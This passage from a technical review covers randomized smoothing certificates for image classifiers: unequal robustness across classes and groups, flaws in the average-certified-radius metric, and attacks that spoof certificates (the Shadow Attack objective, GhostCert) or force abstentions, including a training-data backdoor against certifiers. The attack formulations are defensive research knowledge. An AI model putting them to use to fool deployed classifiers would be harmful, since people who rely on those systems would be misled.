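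For the noise-trained network at σ = 0.5, the method raised accuracy on the worst class from 14% to 20% at radius 0.5 (three images) and from 2% to 4% at radius 1.0 (one image), with almost no change in overall accuracy. Four methods borrowed from work on other defences gained at most two images at these radii. Retraining may help a little, but a large gap between classes remains with all of these methods.

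The low-compute proxy certificates of Zargarbashi and colleagues also treat classes unequally. On CIFAR-10 at σ = 0.5 and radius 0.12, the proxy approved 67.7% of automobiles and 23.0% of cats. At radius 0.25, it approved 54.7% of automobiles and 7.9% of cats. Approvals were also false more often for cats, at 12% compared with 5% for automobiles. The proxy's guarantee permits these differences because it holds only on average. Setting a separate threshold for each class would help, but would require at least 62 calibration images per class at radius 0.25 and 244 at radius 0.5.

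When only some mistakes are harmful, a certificate that covers just those mistakes can be more useful. *Provably Robust Cost-Sensitive Learning via Randomized Smoothing* (Xin, Backes and Zhang, 2023) gives the example of a malignant tumour labelled as benign. Its certificate replaces the runner-up's probability in the radius formula with that of the most likely harmful label. For example, the winning label might have 60% of the votes, a harmless alternative 35% and the harmful label 5%. At σ = 0.5, ignoring sampling error, the usual two-class formula gives a radius of 0.13, while the radius against the harmful label is 0.47. If every mistake on a class is harmful, the radius is no larger than the standard one.

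### How average certified radius hides the losers

Many papers summarise a smoothed classifier by its average certified radius, counting wrongly labelled images as zero. *Average Certified Radius is a Poor Metric for Randomized Smoothing* (Sun, Mao and colleagues, 2025) shows that this average can be badly misleading. On a test set with two equally common classes, with σ = 1, α = 0.001 and 50 noisy copies per image, a classifier that gives every input the same label has an average radius of 0.565, even though it mislabels half of the images. A classifier that labels every image correctly, with p_A = 0.9, has an average radius of only 0.544.

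The order also depends on the sample count. With 100 copies the better classifier has the higher average, 0.756 to 0.750, but with 200 its average is lower again, 0.909 to 0.913, and it stays lower as the count grows. At 100,000 copies the averages are about 1.26 and 1.91.

This happens because Φ⁻¹ rises steeply as p_A approaches 1. Raising p_A from 0.99 to 0.999 adds about 0.7σ to the radius, as much as raising it from 0 to 0.76. An image with p_A below one half adds nothing to the average, so a training method can score well by pushing p_A close to 1 on easy images while neglecting the hard ones.

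Sun and colleagues found this pattern in the leading training methods. On CIFAR-10 at σ = 0.5, ordinary noise training gave an average radius of 0.562 and clean accuracy of 68.7%. CAT-RS raised the average radius to 0.757 but lowered clean accuracy to 62.3%. They then built a method that deliberately discards hard images and concentrates on easy ones. It reached the highest average radius, 0.760, with clean accuracy of 59.3%.

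These methods do help at large radii. At radius 1.5, CAT-RS certified 27.1% of images correctly, compared with 9.4% for noise training. The loss of clean accuracy was mostly smaller on ImageNet, where CAT-RS lost none at σ = 1.0. But a user who needs every class to work should be wary of a method promoted mainly for its average radius. Sun and colleagues recommend publishing the distribution of p_A instead of the average radius. If one classifier has a larger share of images than another above every value of p_A from 0.5 to 1, it is better at any sample count.

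### Groups that cut across classes

Robustness can also differ between groups of people whom the class labels do not identify. In *Fairness Through Robustness*, Nanda, Dooley and colleagues (2021) trained networks to predict age from UTKFace, a set of face photographs labelled by age, gender and race. For each group, they measured the share of images that the network classified correctly and whose estimated distance from a decision boundary exceeded a threshold. When the estimate is a certified radius, this share is the group's certified accuracy.

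Photographs of people labelled as black tended to be less robust than the rest in all the fully trained networks, and photographs of people labelled as Asian tended to be more robust. Other differences, such as those for people aged 15 to 25, varied between networks. Networks pretrained on ImageNet already showed some of the differences after a single pass through the face data.

Certified radii are an imperfect guide to differences in robustness between groups in the original network, because smoothing produces a different classifier. Nanda and colleagues compared the radii with exact distances from a simple linear model. The two measures agreed on whether a group was more or less robust than the rest in 101 of 151 cases; about half would agree by chance. For anyone deploying the smoothed classifier, though, its certified accuracy is the relevant measure. Nanda and colleagues stress that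 predicting age from a face is a questionable task, so their results are best read as a reason to test for group differences in other systems.

### What to report

A useful report lists the clean accuracy of every class at each σ being considered, next to the accuracy of an ordinary, unsmoothed network on the same images. This separates the accuracy lost to smoothing from the difficulty of the class. The report should also give each class's certified accuracy at the radii that matter to the user, and the share of each class's images on which the procedure abstains. One certification run per σ covers all the radii, because the vote counts determine the radius for each image.

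Accuracy measured on one class is imprecise when that class has few test images. With 50 images, a measured accuracy of 50% has a margin of error of about 14 points, and reducing that to 5 points takes about 400 images. For CIFAR-10, certifying 400 images from each class at 15 seconds per image takes about 17 hours. ImageNet's validation set has only 50 images per class, so anyone who depends on a particular ImageNet class will need to collect more images of it.

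## Relying on a certificate for an untrusted image

A certificate covers only images close to the one the classifier received, which an attacker may already have altered. The classifier can therefore mislabel a manipulated image and still issue a valid certificate for the wrong label, known as a spoofed certificate. *Position* points out that academic tests hide this problem because the experimenter knows the true labels. Someone who receives an image from a stranger does not know its true label.

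### How far the attacker must move the image

Suppose that the original image x has one label with certified radius r, and the altered image x′ has a different label with certified radius r′. If the two images were less than r + r′ apart, some point on the straight line between them would lie within r of x and within r′ of x′. The smoothed classifier would have to give that point both labels, which is impossible. Therefore

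‖x − x′‖ ≥ r + r′.

Each certificate is false with probability at most α, so this inequality fails with probability at most 2α. No larger lower bound on the distance holds in general. If the base classifier has a flat boundary at distance r from x, an attacker can move the image straight through the boundary to a point r′ beyond it, a total distance of exactly r + r′.

Vo, Haq and colleagues (2025), in *Certified but Fooled! Breaking Certified Defences with Ghost Certificates*, show an ImageNet picture with a certified radius of 0.40 and an altered version with a wrong label and a certified radius of 1.23. Both certificates can be true if the pictures are at least 1.63 apart, the sum of the two radii, and the change had size 4. With σ = 0.5 and the 1,000 noisy copies they used, 1.23 is the largest radius any picture can get, genuine or altered, so apparently every noisy copy of the altered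 picture got the wrong label.

A change of size 4 can be hard to see. Spread evenly over an ImageNet picture, it alters each pixel value by less than 3 steps out of 255. A certified radius of 1 only covers evenly spread changes of less than one step per pixel value. A person could therefore overlook changes well outside the certified radius.

The recipient knows r′ but not r. If the classifier would have labelled the original differently, the attacker must have moved it by at least r′. The certificate therefore protects the recipient only if something else limits the attacker to changes smaller than r′. *Position* concludes that the recipient can reliably act only on the absence of a certificate, but this is doubtful too, because the procedure also abstains on some unaltered images.

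### The Shadow Attack

Ghiasi, Shafahi and Goldstein (2020), in *Breaking certified defenses*, were the first to design an attack that aims for a wrong label and a large certified radius together. Most earlier attacks capped the ℓ2 distance or a similar measure. Their Shadow Attack removes the cap and instead penalises the kinds of change that people notice. For an image x and a wrong label y′, it searches for the change δ that minimises

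L(x + δ, y′) + λ₁C(δ) + λ₂TV(δ) + λ₃D(δ).

L is the base classifier's loss for the wrong label, averaged over many noisy copies. It is small when the classifier gives nearly all the copies that label, which also produces a large radius. C measures the average shift in each colour channel. TV, the total variation, adds up the differences between neighbouring pixels, so penalising it keeps the change smooth. D measures how much the changes to red, green and blue differ, so penalising it favours lightening and darkening over new colours. The weights λ₁, λ₂ and λ₃ set the balance among these terms. The attack repeats the search for different wrong labels and keeps the best result.

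In one example, a black swan became a "hook" with a large certified radius. Among images on which the smoothed classifier did not abstain, the attack always found a mislabelled version. A stricter form, which changes all three colour channels equally, succeeded on 98.5%. These are the mean certified radii:

| Images | σ | Natural | Attacked |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 0.12 | 0.14 | 0.22 |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.25 | 0.30 | 0.35 |
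| CIFAR-10 | 0.50 | 0.47 | 0.65 |
| CIFAR-10 | 1.00 | 0.78 | 0.85 |
| ImageNet | 0.25 | 0.30 | 0.31 |
| ImageNet | 0.50 | 0.61 | 0.38 |
| ImageNet | 1.00 | 1.04 | 0.64 |

Ghiasi and colleagues report much smaller radii for attacked images on ImageNet at σ = 0.5 and σ = 1.0, which contradicts their statement that attacked images had larger radii on average across their models and noise levels. The attack tried only ten of the 999 wrong labels on ImageNet to save computing time, which may have put it at a disadvantage.

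Rejecting images with small radii would not reliably keep out attacked images. On CIFAR-10, such a rule would tend to reject genuine images before attacked ones. It would work better on ImageNet at σ = 0.5, but the radii of the two groups overlap. If the radii roughly follow bell curves with the reported means and spreads, a minimum radius of 0.5 would reject about 31% of natural images and still admit about 26% of attacked ones. Better training doesn't clearly help either. With SmoothAdv on CIFAR-10 at σ = 0.5, natural images had a mean radius of 0.60 and attacked images 0.65.

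The problem also affects certificates made without random noise. Ghiasi and colleagues also attacked CROWN-IBP, which calculates how far a small change to every pixel value could shift the network's output. For a permitted change of 2 steps out of 255 per pixel value, their text gives a success rate of roughly 15%, but their table implies averages of 46% for small networks and 50% for large ones. Even the lower figure would show that CROWN-IBP certificates can be spoofed.

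### Smaller changes with GhostCert

The Shadow Attack often makes large changes. For the picture with the original radius of 0.40, it needed a change of size 13.28 to reach a spoofed radius of 1.14. Vo and colleagues used an attack called GhostCert to reach 1.23 with a change of size 4.

GhostCert replaces the three penalties with a firm limit on the ℓ2 size of the change. It also alters only five regions of the picture. One tool outlines the objects, another estimates which areas matter most to the classifier's decision, and the attack picks the regions that best match those areas. In both GhostCert and the Shadow Attack, the attacker optimises over many noisy copies and has full access to the network.

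Vo and colleagues tested limits from 2 to 10 on ImageNet, using 100 correctly classified pictures for each combination of model and noise level. Against a single ResNet-50, GhostCert succeeded more often than the Shadow Attack at every noise level. Against an ensemble of three networks at σ = 0.25, GhostCert's success rate was about 100%, compared with 40% for the Shadow Attack. When the attacker had to produce a specific wrong label, GhostCert's rate was over 80% and the Shadow Attack's was just over 20%. Higher noise levels made this targeted attack harder.

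Vo and colleagues also attacked DensePure, which puts a diffusion denoiser in front of a large transformer. At σ = 0.25, GhostCert's success rate ranged from 30% to 100% depending on the size limit, and the Shadow Attack's from 30% to 65%. GhostCert's spoofed radii were similar to or slightly smaller than the Shadow Attack's. They still judge DensePure the most effective of the three defences.

The untargeted success rates, including the DensePure figures above, may overstate how often an attacker could obtain a spoofed certificate. The main text defines success as misclassification, but the formula in the appendix counts every image "not certified as" its original label. This appears to include abstentions, which yield no certificate. The targeted rates are safer evidence because they count only images certified with the chosen wrong label.

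Choosing the regions carefully may matter less than the design suggests. In a trial on 20 images against the ensemble, at σ = 0.5 and a limit of 10, the untargeted attack succeeded on 90% of them with either the chosen regions or a random half of the pixels. Targeted attacks succeeded on six images (30%) with the chosen regions and one (5%) with the random half.

In a user study, online workers judged which of two attacked pictures looked more natural. They chose GhostCert's picture over the Shadow Attack's 74% of the time at a limit of 2 and between 58% and 69% of the time at higher limits. Because the workers only compared attacked pictures with each other, the study doesn't establish that people would fail to notice the manipulation when checking a single picture.

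### No certificate was false

Both attack papers acknowledge that the certificates they obtained remain correct. Vo and colleagues call their work "a cautionary tale" about treating a certificate as a sign that the label is right.

*Getting A-Round Guarantees* (2022) went further, claiming that rounding errors in computer arithmetic allow attacks inside the certified radius. Voráček and Hein could not reproduce its attack on randomized smoothing. They suspect that the attack tried many candidate images and counted a success if the sampled vote went against the original label even once, so some would succeed by luck even if the ideal label never changed. They did build a contrived classifier to show that rounding errors can break a certificate, but the spoofing attacks don't need rounding errors.

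A certificate that rules out small changes is useful to someone who knows that the attacker can make only small changes. A defender of certificates could argue that it is worth something even when large changes remain possible. *Position* considers this argument and replies that people who hear the word "guarantee" may neglect other protections. That is a prediction about users, and it depends on how a system presents its certificates. For users who don't know the attacker is limited to small changes, a large radius displayed next to a wrong label could do harm by discouraging them from checking the label.

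### Radii as a guide for attackers

Publishing certified radii can also help an attacker find smaller changes. Cullen, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *Et Tu Certifications*, use each radius to plan the next step. While the image still has its correct label, the attacker must move at least as far as the radius to have any chance of changing it. Once the label is wrong, the attacker can move back towards the original by up to the new radius without losing the wrong label.

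On CIFAR-10 at σ = 0.5, the new attack succeeded on 91% of images with a median change of 0.83, compared with 92% and 0.92 for a standard attack. On ImageNet, the median change was 1.14 for the new attack and 2.05 for the standard one, but the new attack succeeded on only 63% of images, compared with 82%. The medians exclude failed attempts, so the new attack's smaller median changes may be partly due to its failures on harder images.

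Cullen and colleagues recommend releasing only the label. The vote shares have to be hidden as well as the radius, because anyone who knows them and σ can calculate the radius. This makes an attack harder for an outsider, who could still train a substitute network and attack that instead. It does not hinder an attacker who has a copy of the classifier and can compute the radii directly. It also withholds the radius from honest users, who may have chosen randomized smoothing to get one.

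### Forcing the classifier to abstain

An attacker who only wants to disrupt a system can make the classifier abstain, which takes a smaller change to the image than spoofing a certificate. The classifier abstains when its top classes are nearly tied, and every path from a certified correct label to a certified wrong one passes through such a near-tie.

In Vo and colleagues' targeted attacks on a single network at σ = 0.5, GhostCert made the classifier abstain on 84% of images at a size limit of 2 and on 38% at a limit of 8. The smaller changes usually broke up the majority without winning one for the chosen label. These tests used 1,000 noisy copies, so the classifier abstained unless one label had about 55% of the votes. With 100,000 copies, 50.5% would be enough. More copies therefore narrow the range of vote shares that leads to abstention, but an attacker can still aim for that range.

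The harm depends on what happens after an abstention. *Availability Attacks Against Neural Network Certifiers Based on Backdoors* (Lorenz, Kwiatkowska and Fritz, 2021) considers systems that pass uncertified inputs to a fallback, such as a human reviewer. An attacker who triggers many abstentions can overload the reviewers or force the operator to accept a less reliable substitute. Human review is also too slow for a car that must detect an obstacle, though it may be fast enough for a mail filter.

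Lorenz and colleagues demonstrated this with a backdoor, a hidden response that the attacker plants during training and later activates with a pattern in the image. Poisoning 1% of the training data reduced the share of certified predictions by up to 95 percentage points. Existing defences against backdoors had little or no effect. Their experiments covered certifiers that compute bounds through the network, so the figures don't apply to randomized smoothing. The fallback is still at risk with randomized smoothing, and the GhostCert results show that an attacker can force abstentions without altering the training data.

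### Smoothing as a practical defence

Settings that produce large certificates do not necessarily resist actual attacks best. In *Randomized Smoothing Under Attack*, Maho, Furon and Le Merrer (2022) tested smoothed ImageNet classifiers against three attacks that use only the returned label, and measured how large a change the attacks needed. Each attack could submit up to 2,000 queries per image.

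Taking fewer noisy copies made the classifier harder to attack, but certification needs many copies. The attacks search for the boundary between two labels by repeatedly halving an interval, but with few copies the label near the boundary varies at random from one query to the next.

Smoothing an ordinary ResNet-50 lowered its accuracy by about 3 percentage points at σ = 0.05 and 12 at σ = 0.15, but the higher noise level did not make the network much more robust. A noise-trained network at σ = 0.25 had larger certificates than the ordinary network at σ = 0.15, yet its accuracy and resistance to attack were about the same. Against one of the three attacks, it did worse than the unsmoothed ordinary network.

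The attacks needed changes at least 30 times as large as the certified radii. Much of this gap probably reflects the weakness of attacks that see only labels, so it does not show that certificates greatly understate a classifier's robustness. Cullen and colleagues, who had access to the network's gradients, found changes to ImageNet images that were typically about 2.3 times the certified radius, although at higher noise levels.

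The benefit of using few copies may not last either. An attacker who knows that the answers are random can submit the same image several times and take the most common label, which restores a sharper boundary but requires more queries. Using a small sample takes little computation and hinders the attacks that Maho and colleagues tried, but it provides no guarantee against an attacker who adapts.

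### Certificates for colour and geometric changes

Another response is to certify the changes that ℓ2 distance handles badly. Turning a photograph by a few degrees, or brightening it, alters many pixel values and can move it far outside any ordinary certified radius. *TSS* (Li, Weber and colleagues, 2021) provides certificates for several such changes.

For brightness, their method takes a vote over copies of the picture with random brightness shifts instead of independent pixel noise. Two brightness shifts combine into one, so the reasoning behind the radius theorem also applies to the size of the shift, and the certificate covers a range of brightness values. Contrast, blur and sideways movement can be treated similarly.

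Rotation is harder because software must estimate new pixel values between the old ones, so two successive rotations don't exactly equal a single larger one. Li and colleagues instead rotate the picture to many closely spaced angles and certify each version with ordinary Gaussian noise. They calculate how far a picture at any angle in between can lie from the nearest of these versions. If this distance is smaller than every certified radius, the label holds for the whole range of angles, and the same method works for resizing.

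Their ImageNet results, in per cent, compare the smoothed classifiers with an ordinary network that scored 74.4% on unaltered pictures:

| Permitted change | Smoothed: clean | Smoothed: certified | Smoothed: attacked | Ordinary: attacked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brightness ±40% | 72.2 | 70.0 | 70.4 | 18.4 |
| Gaussian blur | 59.2 | 51.6 | 52.6 | 8.2 |
| Shift of up to 100 pixels | 72.6 | 50.0 | 69.2 | 46.2 |
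| Rotation ±30° | 46.2 | 30.4 | 37.8 | 37.0 |
| Resizing ±30% | 50.8 | 26.4 | 36.4 | 49.8 |

The method is very effective for brightness and blur. For rotation, the smoothed classifier was barely more accurate under attack than the ordinary network, and for resizing it was much less accurate. Its advantage in those cases is the guarantee, but its clean accuracy is more than 20 points lower. Certification usually takes between 200 and 2,000 seconds per ImageNet image.

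These certificates would not stop the spoofing attacks. A brightness certificate covers a uniform shift, but the Shadow Attack lightens some parts of a picture and darkens others, and GhostCert changes selected regions. Li and colleagues can combine rotation and brightness with an allowance for arbitrary pixel changes, but they tested an allowance of only 0.05 in ℓ2 distance, far below the sizes of 4 and 13.28 in the example above.

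The certified range is also measured from the submitted picture, as an ordinary certified radius is. If an attacker has already rotated a photograph by 90°, a certificate for rotations of up to 30° does not cover the upright original.

*Certified Robustness under Heterogeneous Perturbations via Hybrid Randomized Smoothing* (2026) extends smoothing to certify a safety filter against simultaneous changes to a text and an image. In a test with 20 examples, an attack aimed directly at the certified probability did not violate the certificate. This is expected if the theorem is correct, and the test does not show what happens when the text or the image changes by more than the certified amount.

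*Semantic Smoothing via Novel View Synthesis for Robust SAR Image Classification* (2026) replaces the pixel noise added to radar images with synthetic views of the same scene. With the same number of classifier evaluations, the method resisted the tested attacks better than randomized smoothing and improved clean accuracy. Those results measure accuracy under particular attacks, so they don't rule out a more effective attack of the same size.
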